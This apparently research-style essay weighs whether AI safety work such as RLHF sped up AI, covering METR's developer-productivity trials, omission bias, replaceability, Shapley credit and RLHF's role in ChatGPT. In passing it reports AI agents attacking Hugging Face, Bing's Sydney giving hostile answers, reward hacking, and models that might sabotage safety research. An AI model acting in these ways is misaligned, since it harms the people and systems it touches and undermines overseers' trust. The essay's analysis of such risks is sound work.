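In most of these experiments people judged their own contribution, but in a trial by the testing organisation METR they judged how much a tool had helped them. Their judgements could be checked because the trial also measured how long tasks took without the tool. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The experimenters then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and versions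 of Anthropic's Claude.

Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. (This S has nothing to do with the safety gain S used earlier.) The developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. The measured effect was an increase of 19%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it, later believed they had needed 80, and actually needed 119.

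The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers' belief was off by 22 percentage points.

The measured times came from the developers' own reports on each task, so their own figures contradicted their estimates. Each had done about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, and the tasks varied in difficulty, which made them hard to compare by feel. People outside the trial made a larger error in their forecasts. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. Their error seems to reflect a shared belief that the tools were good rather than self-flattery, since they were not judging their own work. The developers' experience seems to have done little to change that belief.

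Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed to it. Several of these were specific to the setting, in which developers worked on large, mature projects they knew well. The researchers warned that AI might well help in other settings, and that later tools might help in this one.

Later AI tools probably did save developers time. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include no effect.

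METR calls these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helped. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason, so the tasks that AI helped with most were often missing. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

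The finding that AI slowed developers down applies to the tools of early 2025 and is out of date for current ones. Better tools do not remove the 39-point gap between belief and measurement, which is an error in self-assessment. If developers had kept believing that AI saved them 20% of their time, they would have been badly wrong in early 2025 and perhaps about right by the end of the year without any improvement in their judgment, so an accurate verdict on past work can also be luck.

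The evidence for the gap is still limited. When METR reviewed the field in May 2026, this trial was the only study it knew of that had both asked people about their productivity gains and measured those gains experimentally in the same group. METR's February report does not compare the new measurements with the developers' beliefs about their own speed.

The May review accompanied a survey in which METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had raised the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR asked respondents how long the same work would have taken without AI, and also what fraction of its value they would still have produced. It had designed these two questions to get roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. People with a settled estimate of what they would have produced without AI would have given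 matching answers, so many respondents may have been working out a figure on the spot.

METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier gap and lowered their estimates towards the truth, but they may have overcorrected or had different kinds of work. The survey did not measure anyone's actual gains, so it can't show which explanation is right. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusual in other ways.

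### Harm done by acting

Omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, could make people too hard on a project. In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron told people about a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one version, he recommends the dressing, hoping to make the opponent ill. In another, the opponent chooses the dressing himself, and the player says nothing because he hopes it will make him ill. Many people judged the recommendation worse than the silence, even though the intention and the result were the same. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the study and also found that people judged the act more harshly.

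The bias has been harder to establish in some other settings. Early experiments suggested that many parents would refuse a vaccine that could kill a child even if the disease was more likely to. Connolly and Reb (2003) argued that those experiments had measured the preference badly, and found little sign of it when they changed the questions.

Omission bias affects how much weight an assessor gives a harm, whereas retrospective credit assignment bias affects how large they think the harm is. Suppose a project has a safety gain of 10 and an acceleration harm of 6, and an assessor estimates both correctly. If the assessor gives double weight to harm caused by action, the project scores 10 − 12 = −2 and looks harmful even though it helped overall. The same assessor might forgive a researcher whose decision to stay out of the field let a less safe system reach the public, because that researcher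 only failed to prevent a harm.

Omission bias would therefore counteract the error that Marks described. It could affect both researchers judging their own projects and outside critics. Critics may be more prone to it, because researchers want to think well of their own work, which works against the bias. But critics who complain that nobody gets credit for restraint are asking people to take omissions more seriously, which is roughly the opposite of omission bias.

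Some people would deny that this is a bias. Many moral traditions hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone who holds that view on reflection makes no mistake by applying it to AI. The tennis player also meant to hurt his opponent, whereas researchers who hastened AI mostly did so as a side effect of something else, which many people would judge less harshly. An assessor who gives extra weight to harm done by acting should say so, because readers who reject that moral view will want to remove the extra weight.

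### What carries over to safety research

The tasks in these experiments were short and had checkable results. The handgrip contest lasted a minute, the riddle teams talked for at most eight minutes, and the developers' tasks took two hours on average. A line of safety research lasts for years, and no one knows its total effect on the AI industry.

Safety research is longer and vaguer than the tasks in these experiments, which probably makes self-assessment less accurate. People claimed credit more accurately when they had something concrete to count, and few researchers can count their effects on investment or on a rival's plans. But the size of the error does not carry over to safety research, so a researcher cannot correct an estimate of how much a project helped by subtracting the 39 points from the developer trial or the 18 points from the riddles.

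The direction of the error is harder to determine. Overclaiming alone would lead researchers to overestimate the harm they caused as well as the good. Self-serving attribution would lower their estimate of the harm, but only if they see acceleration as a failure, and some do not. None of these experiments tested how people weigh an intended benefit against a diffuse side effect of the same work, which is the judgment safety researchers have to make. The experiments therefore make it plausible, but do not show, that researchers count gains more fully than harms.

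Safety researchers may also be better at judging their own contributions than the average participant. Many of them write about bias, and some publish their reasoning for others to criticize. Of the people studied, METR's staff are the most similar to this group, and their low estimates suggest that knowing about an error changes what people report. But the changed reports may still be inaccurate. In several of the group studies, simple prompts, such as asking people to list their collaborators first, reduced overclaiming but often left the total credit claimed above 100%.

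The sabotaging managers are also a reason to be cautious about regret. A researcher who comes to believe their work was harmful may overrate the harm because they remember their own part in it so well. People often find such a confession especially credible because it goes against the speaker's interest. The speaker is unlikely to be flattering themselves deliberately, but their estimate of the harm may still be inaccurate.

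## When is "someone else would have done it" a fair argument?

A researcher whose work sped up AI can argue that someone else would soon have done the same work. If so, the researcher caused less harm than it seems. But that other person might also have produced the safety benefit, in which case the researcher did less good than it seems too. Critics allege that safety researchers apply this argument to the harm but forget it when they count the benefit.

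In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, after ChatGPT came out, Christiano wrote that the more commercially important RLHF became, the more certain it was that others would have developed it. Habryka recalled that over the previous two years, people defending RLHF research had told him almost the opposite, that the work mattered because it probably would not happen without them. He had talked to several people, including Christiano, and warned that he might be misremembering the details. He did not quote any of the conversations, and different people may have made the two claims without anyone contradicting themselves.

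Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually. He thought doing it early was valuable because researchers could then start on the better methods meant to follow it. He thought the commercial effects did not depend on this head start, because companies would have developed RLHF once it mattered to them. He therefore had a reason to treat the benefit and the harm differently, but that reason holds only if other companies would have built RLHF in time.

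The commenter under *What just happened?* who called the pattern a kind of accounting fraud was replying to an argument about AI capabilities in general, not RLHF in particular. The argument was that more capable AI may be the most likely path to safety, since nobody can uninvent the technology and secret research would continue even if commercial research stopped. The commenter said that only such accounting could lead to that conclusion. That claim is too strong, because a benefit can be harder to replace than the harm that comes with it.

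### Two rates of replacement

Let B be a project's benefit and H its harm, before any allowance for replacement. Let r_B be the share of the benefit that would have happened anyway, and r_H the share of the harm. Then:

net effect = B(1 − r_B) − H(1 − r_H)

(The safety gain S and acceleration harm A used earlier already left out whatever would have happened anyway, so S is B(1 − r_B) and A is H(1 − r_H).)

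With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 12, the result depends heavily on the two rates:

| Benefit that would have happened anyway | Harm that would have happened anyway | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −2 |
| 80% | 80% | −0.4 |
| 20% | 80% | +5.6 |
| 80% | 20% | −7.6 |

When the two rates are equal, the net effect is (1 − r)(B − H). Replaceability then makes the project's effect smaller, but it can't turn a harmful project into a helpful one. If a researcher is right that "others would have done all of this", that shows at most that the work made little difference.

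The researcher can conclude that this project helped only by arguing that the benefit was harder to replace than the harm, even if only slightly. If 75% of the 10 units of benefit and 80% of the 12 units of harm would have happened anyway, the net effect is 2.5 − 2.4, or +0.1. Nobody can estimate these shares to within five percentage points, so when a project's benefit and harm are close in size, an assessor can reach either verdict from reasonable-looking guesses.

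The last row of the table shows the reverse mistake, which critics make if they treat only the safety gains as replaceable.

### When the rates can differ

The two rates may differ because the people who would have replaced a safety researcher had other aims. A company that wants a chatbot has a strong reason to develop a training method that makes the chatbot pleasant to use, but less reason to study how that method will fail when models become better than their human judges. If the company had done the work instead, the product would have arrived at about the same time, but there would have been less safety research.

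Christiano also argued that others might have chosen cruder methods than RLHF, which lets developers change what they reward. He thought it was good to push the field towards something clean and flexible. This benefit could remain even if rivals would have released an equally popular chatbot on the same day.

A low replacement rate matters little if the benefit is small, and Christiano described a problem of this kind. The methods he had hoped to build on RLHF mostly did not work well with models as large as GPT-3. He had expected interesting results from much smaller models but underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on problems that small models were good enough to study. He called this the most compelling argument he knew against the work's impact. Ngo is harsher and writes that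 the next step after RLHF more or less never came.

The argument also depends on who the "someone else" is. Ngo expects that the team behind ChatGPT told themselves somebody else would release such a product if they did not. But he points out that people who said they were motivated by safety were deeply involved in all three ChatGPT-like systems of 2022, at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Even if each group was right that stopping alone would change little, they could not all use this to show that the product was inevitable, because each was relying on the others to go ahead.

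Ngo advises people to decide as if they were choosing for a much larger group, partly because others copy respected researchers. One commenter applied much the same test and reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that if everyone worried about AI had stayed away 15 years ago, Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Nvidia and many academics would still have made progress, though more slowly, and the people building AI would have cared less about the danger. Ngo accepts part of this. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, claims that large language models could only have come from that company, but Ngo disagrees because he thinks she underestimates how much cheaper computing was becoming.

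Doing work that someone else would have done also frees that person to do something else. Marks thinks that safety work that improves products often substitutes for capabilities work, because companies can assign researchers who don't care much about safety to do it. When a safety researcher takes on such a task, the engineer who would have done it may work on making the next model more powerful instead. In that case, the product improves by the same amount on the same date, but AI development still speeds up. An assessor who considers only whether the company would have fixed the problem anyway would miss this effect.

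### Delay instead of shares

Commenting on Christiano's defence of RLHF, a reader argued that if others would have done the work anyway, it must have been neutral overall. Christiano replied that doing things sooner, or in a different way, matters. By the commenter's reasoning, he said, building larger language models would have had no effect on the arrival of advanced AI, since people would eventually have built them for other reasons. He thinks the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner.

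A share such as 80% hides this, because its size depends on how far ahead the assessor looks. Suppose a method has effects that build up evenly over T months, and without the project another team would have produced the same method d months later. The share that would have happened anyway is then:

r = 1 − d/T

If someone else would have produced the method 12 months later, the share of its benefit that would have come anyway is 50% over two years, 80% over five years and 90% over ten. The project is the same in each case, so it is clearer to say that it brought the method forward by a year.

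Christiano's argument about RLHF can be expressed this way. Suppose that without the safety team, companies would have built the chatbot six months later, but nobody would have started the follow-up safety research for another three years. Over five years, 90% of the harm and 40% of the benefit would have happened anyway. If the total benefit is 10 and the total harm is 12, the project added 6 of benefit and 1.2 of harm, for a net effect of +4.8. If the safety research would also have started only six months later, the project added 1 of benefit and 1.2 of harm, for a net effect of −0.2. The case for the project therefore depends mostly on the claim that safety research would have taken much longer to catch up than the product.

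These numbers are invented, and real effects do not build up evenly. The lead can grow, because early progress speeds up later progress, or shrink, if rivals would have learned from earlier failures and moved faster once they started. "Brought forward by six months" is therefore incomplete unless we know what came forward, since a training method could arrive six months early and advanced AI only a few days early.

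Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude may show how long one company's restraint can delay a technology. Dario Amodei has said in an interview that Anthropic had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but didn't release it for fear of speeding up a race. A commenter who repeated this claim wanted confirmation from someone with less of a stake in the story. If the claim is true, Anthropic's restraint delayed the chatbot boom only until ChatGPT came out.

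The commenter thought it fairly likely that if Anthropic had gone first, their grandmother would now use Claude instead of ChatGPT, and that Anthropic would have more influence with the public. Restraint can change who leads the field even when it barely changes the date. Whether that counts for or against holding back depends on how each company would have used its lead.

### Dividing credit between several contributors

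Counterfactual impact gives odd results when several teams could have done the same work. Suppose two teams each build a chatbot and a commercial race follows, which either chatbot alone would have started. If only one team had stopped, the race would still have happened, so each team has a counterfactual impact of zero. But the race would not have happened if both had stopped.

The opposite happens when both teams are necessary for the race, for example because one has the training method and the other has the computers. If either had stopped, there would have been no race, so each has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole race. The two impacts then add up to twice what actually happened.

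The Shapley value divides credit for an outcome so that the contributors' shares always add up to the whole. Each contributor's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

When either team alone is enough, the team that joins first adds everything and the other adds nothing. Each team comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets half the credit. When both teams are needed, the team that joins last adds everything, and each again gets half.

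The history of AI is closer to a mixture of the two cases. Suppose a race needs a training method from one research group and a product from either of two companies. The three can join in six orders. In four of them, the research group joins after at least one company and so completes the combination. Each company completes it in only one order, when it joins after the research group and before the other company.

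| What the race needs | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two teams | 0 each | 1/2 each |
| Both teams | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| A research group and either of two companies | Research group 1, companies 0 each | Research group 2/3, companies 1/6 each |

Counterfactual impact is the right measure for someone deciding whether to take part, given what others will do. If the other team will certainly go ahead, a researcher who stays out prevents nothing, even if their Shapley value is a half. The Shapley value suits people who want to divide praise, blame or a prize afterwards. It gives redundant contributors a share of the responsibility for a harm they caused together, whereas judging each of them by counterfactual impact would hold none of them responsible.

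A field deciding on shared rules needs more than these two figures. It also needs the counterfactual impact of the whole group, which is how different the outcome would have been if everyone who followed the rule had stopped. In the example where either team is enough, the group's impact is the entire race.

The Shapley value is no easier to estimate, because an assessor has to know what every combination of contributors would have achieved. With ten contributors, there are 1,024 combinations. The shares also depend on which contributors the assessor includes. Adding a third team that could have started the race alone cuts each share from a half to a third, even though the first two teams' work is the same.

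An assessor can also cheat by switching between the measures. Suppose either of two teams could have produced both the safety gain and the race. A researcher on one team could use the Shapley share for the gain and claim half the credit, then use counterfactual impact for the race and take none of the blame. Someone who wanted to condemn the researcher could do the reverse.

When the married couples described earlier claimed shares of responsibility that added up to more than 100%, at least one spouse had to be wrong, but counterfactual impacts can add up to more than 100% without any of them being wrong. Christiano at first objected that if Habryka gave every important cause of the AI boom as large an effect as he gave ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the total to be explained. He later noted in Habryka's defence that separate effects do not have to add up to 100%.

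### Problems that companies will solve anyway

The replaceability argument can also count against safety researchers, because companies have their own reasons to fix some safety problems. Raemon, another of the people who run LessWrong, made this case in a comment on *What just happened?*, using a distinction from the researcher Wei Dai. A safety problem is "legible" if companies and politicians can easily see and understand it, and "illegible" if they can't. Companies will work on legible problems without encouragement, especially those that make products worse, but nobody is likely to pay them to work on illegible ones.

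Raemon argued that solving legible problems early does not help much. Sooner or later, a company has an accident that chief executives and politicians notice, such as the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Researchers then have a real example to study. If safety researchers had not helped companies move faster, the accident would have come later. People would have had about as much time to learn from it afterwards, and more years beforehand to think about illegible problems.

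He accepts that most work on illegible problems may come to nothing, but thinks some might succeed and that even a record of failed approaches would be useful. Unless someone has a specific argument to the contrary, he expects commercially useful safety work to be "probably worse than useless". In the formula, others would have supplied the benefit of such work anyway, while the time it takes away from illegible problems is a real loss.

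One reply was that Raemon had conflated two levels of legibility. A problem may be clear enough for a company to work on it but not clear enough to make the world pause until someone solves it. Only a pause would guarantee enough time after the accident. If companies keep going, they may reach dangerous systems before they have finished work on even the legible problems, and in that case researchers' early work would matter.

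The person who made this reply accepted a weaker version of the argument. The more legible a problem is, the more likely companies are to invest in it or governments are to slow things down, so an individual who works on it adds less than they might think. Making problems legible is therefore unusually valuable, for example by measuring how dangerous AI systems are. The same person thinks most technical staff at Anthropic would probably do much more good at an independent or government body that tests AI.

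This weaker version seems right to me as a rule for estimating replacement, except that the rate varies even among problems that every company can see. A company will quickly fix a chatbot that ignores instructions, because it loses customers every day. The company has less commercial reason to fix a model that might one day help to sabotage safety research, since that risk loses it no customers now, even if everyone there understands the danger.

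Marks had credited safety work with some of the good behaviour of current models. Another commenter criticised how Marks had imagined a world without that work. If models had behaved badly, the commenter argued, companies would have faced lawsuits, arrests or regulation and could not have kept releasing models at the same pace. Without releases, they would have had less money to develop the next model.

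An assessor has to choose one imagined world without the safety work and use it to judge both the benefits and the harms. If nobody else would have made the models safe enough to sell, fewer people would have used them, so safety work gets less credit for preventing accidents and more blame for speeding up AI. If companies would have made the models safe themselves, safety researchers deserve less credit and less blame.

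### Would slower progress now mean faster progress later?

Raemon allowed that overhang might be a good reply to his argument. Christiano had used it to defend RLHF, arguing that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, but once people realised their mistake, they would have invested heavily and caught up quickly. He similarly argued that investing now in AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, uses up the easy improvements and so slows later progress.

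He extended this to spending. He would rather see the first AI able to transform society come from a training run costing $10 billion than from one costing $1 billion. To make its next run ten times as expensive, a company that has spent $1 billion needs $10 billion, while one that has spent $10 billion needs $100 billion. Raising that much and building the computers would probably take longer.

An invented timetable shows where he and Raemon differ. Suppose early work makes AI nearly dangerous in year 10, and that without it this would happen a year later:

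| | Nearly dangerous | Dangerous | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the early work | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 |
| Without it, if nobody catches up | Year 11 | Year 15 | 4 |
| Without it, if AI developers mostly catch up | Year 11 | Year 14.2 | 3.2 |

Raemon's argument fits the second row, where holding back gives the world an extra year without losing any time later. Christiano thinks something like the third row is more likely. In that case, holding back delays dangerous AI by only 0.2 years and takes 0.8 years from the period when researchers can study nearly dangerous systems, which is when he expects most useful safety work to happen. He thinks the overhang cancels most, but not all, of the benefit of avoiding RLHF.

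Christiano's premise that most useful safety work happens late also implies that early safety work is worth less, including the work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He can answer that later researchers needed the early work as a foundation. But then he has to show that they could not have done that work quickly themselves, even though he expects companies to catch up quickly on capabilities.

Ngo mainly objects that people can use the overhang argument to excuse speeding up almost anything. Someone who wants to improve algorithms can say that a shortage of computers will hold AI back later, and someone who wants to invest in computers can name a different shortage. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps" because the supposed limit is always whatever safety researchers have not yet decided to work on. If they speed up all of algorithms, investment and public understanding, little remains to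 slow AI down later. He adds that progress normally builds on itself, so an early start should usually lead to more progress later.

His example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who argued that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the danger from unused computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power. Ngo took this to mean that Altman had been lying about his motives. Whether or not Altman lied, the chip plans undercut his argument, because it works only if hardware stays scarce.

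Defenders replied that hardware had been their main concern from the start. That answers the charge that they keep changing the bottleneck, but not the problem that impressive AI attracts money for more hardware. One defender conceded that this problem could undermine the argument and said he had not worked through the details. Another person argued that an arms race would have expanded the supply of hardware whenever it began, and faster if it had begun later. The amount of catching up after a delay therefore depends on whether a later boom would have been steeper, and nobody in the thread estimated that.

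Ngo also raised the possibility of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates sharply without new hardware. He does not expect this, but says many safety researchers now take it seriously. He argues that if they are right, work that people justified as reducing the hardware overhang has brought the singularity closer. A defender of that work answered that such a takeoff would still be slower if it began earlier, when there were fewer computers to run it on. Someone else replied that the takeoff now looks most likely to begin just as investment in hardware is growing fastest, in which case the attempts to use up the overhang came at about the worst possible time.

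The overhang argument has lost some supporters. One commenter who once found it extremely convincing now doubts that delaying the language model boom by four years would have made later progress much faster. Marks thinks most of Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF look solid in retrospect, but he called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect" and credited Ngo's point about software.

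## How much did RLHF contribute to ChatGPT?

Christiano defends his research partly by claiming that ChatGPT would have succeeded without RLHF, while Habryka and Ngo think RLHF mattered a great deal. Nobody involved doubts that OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, but this doesn't show that the safety researchers who developed it made a difference to ChatGPT's success. They did only if a chatbot without RLHF would have done worse or come later, and if nobody else would have developed RLHF in time.

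### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The work began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour they preferred. After about an hour of these judgments, a simulated robot could do a backflip, which is hard to define with a scoring rule. Three of the six authors, including Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI, and the other three, including Leike, worked at DeepMind.

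"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives a safety reason for the work, which is that a program trained on a simple scoring rule often finds a way to score well without doing what people want. The paper links this to the worry that AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with human values. It also says the work could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly", so the work had a capabilities purpose from the start.

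*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon, Christiano, Amodei, Irving and colleagues, applied RLHF to language models. The models needed very little data to learn to continue a text in a particular style, but when summarising articles, they mostly copied from them.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to summaries, this time of Reddit posts. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), they argued that imitating human-written summaries is only a rough way to get good ones, and human judges preferred their model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. According to a comment under *What just happened?*, Yudkowsky, usually a severe critic of AI companies, liked the follow-up work on summaries because the researchers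 had realised that the method fails if pushed too hard and had measured when this happens.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) came next. One co-author was John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning and worked mainly on reinforcement learning. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting WebGPT as an alignment project, arguing that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. This helped persuade several safety-minded researchers to join. In the acknowledgements, Nakano and colleagues thank Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, and Amodei for suggesting work on factual mistakes.

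OpenAI's alignment team, led by Leike and Ryan Lowe, built InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to correct GPT-3's tendency to make things up, produce toxic text and ignore instructions. They described their work as part of the same research programme as the papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020, and noted that several proposals for aligning superhuman AI use RLHF as a building block.

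ChatGPT drew on both projects. Ngo explains that his source on the team called it "WebGPT minus the Web" because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training, and ChatGPT left out the web browsing, which was unreliable. This is a credible account of where ChatGPT came from, but it omits the base model, which had improved a lot since GPT-3.

### What Habryka and Christiano disagree about

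Habryka argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it. He thought RLHF removed a commercial bottleneck, because earlier chatbots had failed mainly by saying controversial things, and such detailed control would have been much harder with supervised fine-tuning. He also argued that ChatGPT was not bound to happen when it did, because a year and a half had passed since GPT-3 without a similar product. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his point about the delay but also left more time for other things to improve.

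Christiano thought the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT by supervised learning on good dialogues. He gave more weight to OpenAI training ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and making it easy for them to try, and to large improvements in the base model that few people outside the field had noticed. He expected the public to notice these improvements eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought the main problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were much weaker.

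Habryka was wrong that RLHF was the only substantial difference. But if OpenAI could offer a free chatbot to the public only because RLHF had made it well behaved, then ChatGPT needed RLHF as well as the interface and free access. The disagreement is therefore about whether a version without RLHF would have been good enough to release and for people to keep using.

One commenter credited ChatGPT's success to its interface, noting that programmers could already use a version of GPT-3.5 that followed instructions, and it had not taken off. Some versions had been available since at least March 2022. This shows that a good model attracts little attention when only programmers use it. However, for most of that time the best instruction-following version, text-davinci-002, did not use full RLHF. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which did use it, only a few days before ChatGPT, so nobody can tell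 how popular that model would have become without the new interface.

### What the InstructGPT experiments measured

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the models' outputs. The contractors then compared InstructGPT with several alternatives on requests from customers whose data had not gone into the training. All the models in this table have 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training:

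| InstructGPT compared with | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on FLAN, a set of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 after fine-tuning on T0, a similar set | 79% |

Ngo used a different result against Christiano. He quoted OpenAI's statement that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a 175-billion-parameter model. He added in square brackets that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning, citing the first figure of the InstructGPT paper. He seems to have misread the figure, which scores every model by how often contractors preferred it to the large supervised model. But according to the caption, the larger model that the small InstructGPT beat was plain GPT-3,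 and Ouyang and colleagues say elsewhere that the two models differ only in InstructGPT's training on human data.

The mistake matters because InstructGPT was trained on example answers and then with RLHF, while plain GPT-3 had neither kind of training. Comparing the two therefore can't show which step helped. The 73.4% result is the relevant one for Christiano's claim because it compares InstructGPT with the supervised model, which was trained on the example answers but not with RLHF. The contractors preferred InstructGPT nearly three times as often as the supervised model.

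The reward model formula given earlier converts InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 to a lead of 1.7 points, and its 73.4% win rate over the supervised model to a lead of 1.0. If leads add up, supervised fine-tuning would have contributed 0.7 points of the lead over GPT-3, and RLHF the other 1.0. This division is only approximate because the leads are not quite consistent. InstructGPT led GPT-3 with examples by only 0.9 points, which would make GPT-3 with examples slightly better than the supervised model, but Ouyang and colleagues ranked the supervised model higher. The margins of error are wide enough to explain the discrepancy.

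The comparison may also be unfair to supervised training. The supervised model learned from about 13,000 requests with example answers. For RLHF, contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A company that didn't know about RLHF could have spent the money for those rankings on more and better examples, and its chatbot might have come closer to InstructGPT.

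Barnes raised another doubt, which Ngo mentions in a footnote. She thought the result was probably inflated because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please the same contractors who judged it. Ouyang and colleagues tested for this by hiring people who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original judges did. That answers much of the objection, although the new judges were still paid contractors from the same agencies rather than the customers who had written the requests. Only about 8% of requests were for chat, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether people would enjoy a long conversation with the model.

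RLHF also needed little computing power. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of what GPT-3 had needed. Habryka could cite this as evidence of a bottleneck, because a small amount of extra training made a large model much more useful. But Christiano could argue that anyone who had such a model also had enough computing power to try RLHF, so somebody soon would have.

### Two models on the same base

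A better test would use the same base model and change only the later training. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close, since both were versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning using a reward model.

Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year agreed, saying that for their purposes the big improvement had come with text-davinci-002 and the gain from text-davinci-003 was much less clear. Another commenter had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for conversation, so that improvement could have come from training on dialogue rather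 than from RLHF.

The training method for text-davinci-002 complicates the comparison further. OpenAI trained it to imitate both answers written by people and the model-written answers that human reviewers rated highest. One commenter counted this as a kind of reinforcement learning, and others disagreed. Some of the highly rated answers may have come from a model already trained with RLHF, though nobody in the discussion knew whether they had. OpenAI also warned that its models could differ in their training data.

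Comparing the two models therefore shows how much a reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm add when human ratings are already available, but not what OpenAI would have lost without any ratings. If the method behind text-davinci-002 would have been enough for ChatGPT, full RLHF was unnecessary, but ChatGPT might still have depended on the idea of learning from people's judgments of a model's answers. The model in the InstructGPT experiments that learned only from human-written examples is better evidence of what would have happened without that idea, and it did noticeably worse.

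### Behaviour under abuse

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that average scores on benign test questions may have little to do with how a model behaves when hostile users attack it. A large company with a reputation to protect might find text-davinci-003 far more profitable than text-davinci-002 even if their scores were similar. Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers modestly and does more to prevent bad ones. Someone replied that the value of preventing bad answers depends on the use, since a person who asks for five answers and keeps the best does not care about the worst. But journalists do care about the worst answers, so Gwern's objection applies to a chatbot that anyone can use.

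The InstructGPT results give little support to the claim that RLHF made models safer. On text chosen to provoke toxic replies, the supervised model was the least toxic of the models Ouyang and colleagues tested, though they suspected that it was giving very short or broken answers. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, about as toxic without that request, and much more toxic when asked to be toxic. In most cases, InstructGPT followed instructions even if they could lead to harm.

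This was partly a choice, because the researchers prioritized helpfulness during training. RLHF encourages whatever the judges reward, and the researchers planned to teach later models to refuse some requests. So the results do not rule out that RLHF made ChatGPT resistant to abuse. Developers also had other tools for this. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work on filtering a chatbot's training data, blocking certain words and fine-tuning on a small set of examples chosen to teach particular values. Christiano thought that if companies had not adopted RLHF, it would most likely have been because cruder methods like these worked just as well.

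The strongest-looking evidence on the other side came from a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. The chatbot, which became known as Sydney, gave some hostile and bizarre answers. In *What just happened?*, Ngo states as fact that Sydney had not been through RLHF, and infers that RLHF was important for making ChatGPT pleasant to use. But when Habryka used the same example against Christiano, he cited a guess by Gwern and made his argument conditional on it being right. Without confirmation from Microsoft, the claim about Sydney's training remains a conjecture.

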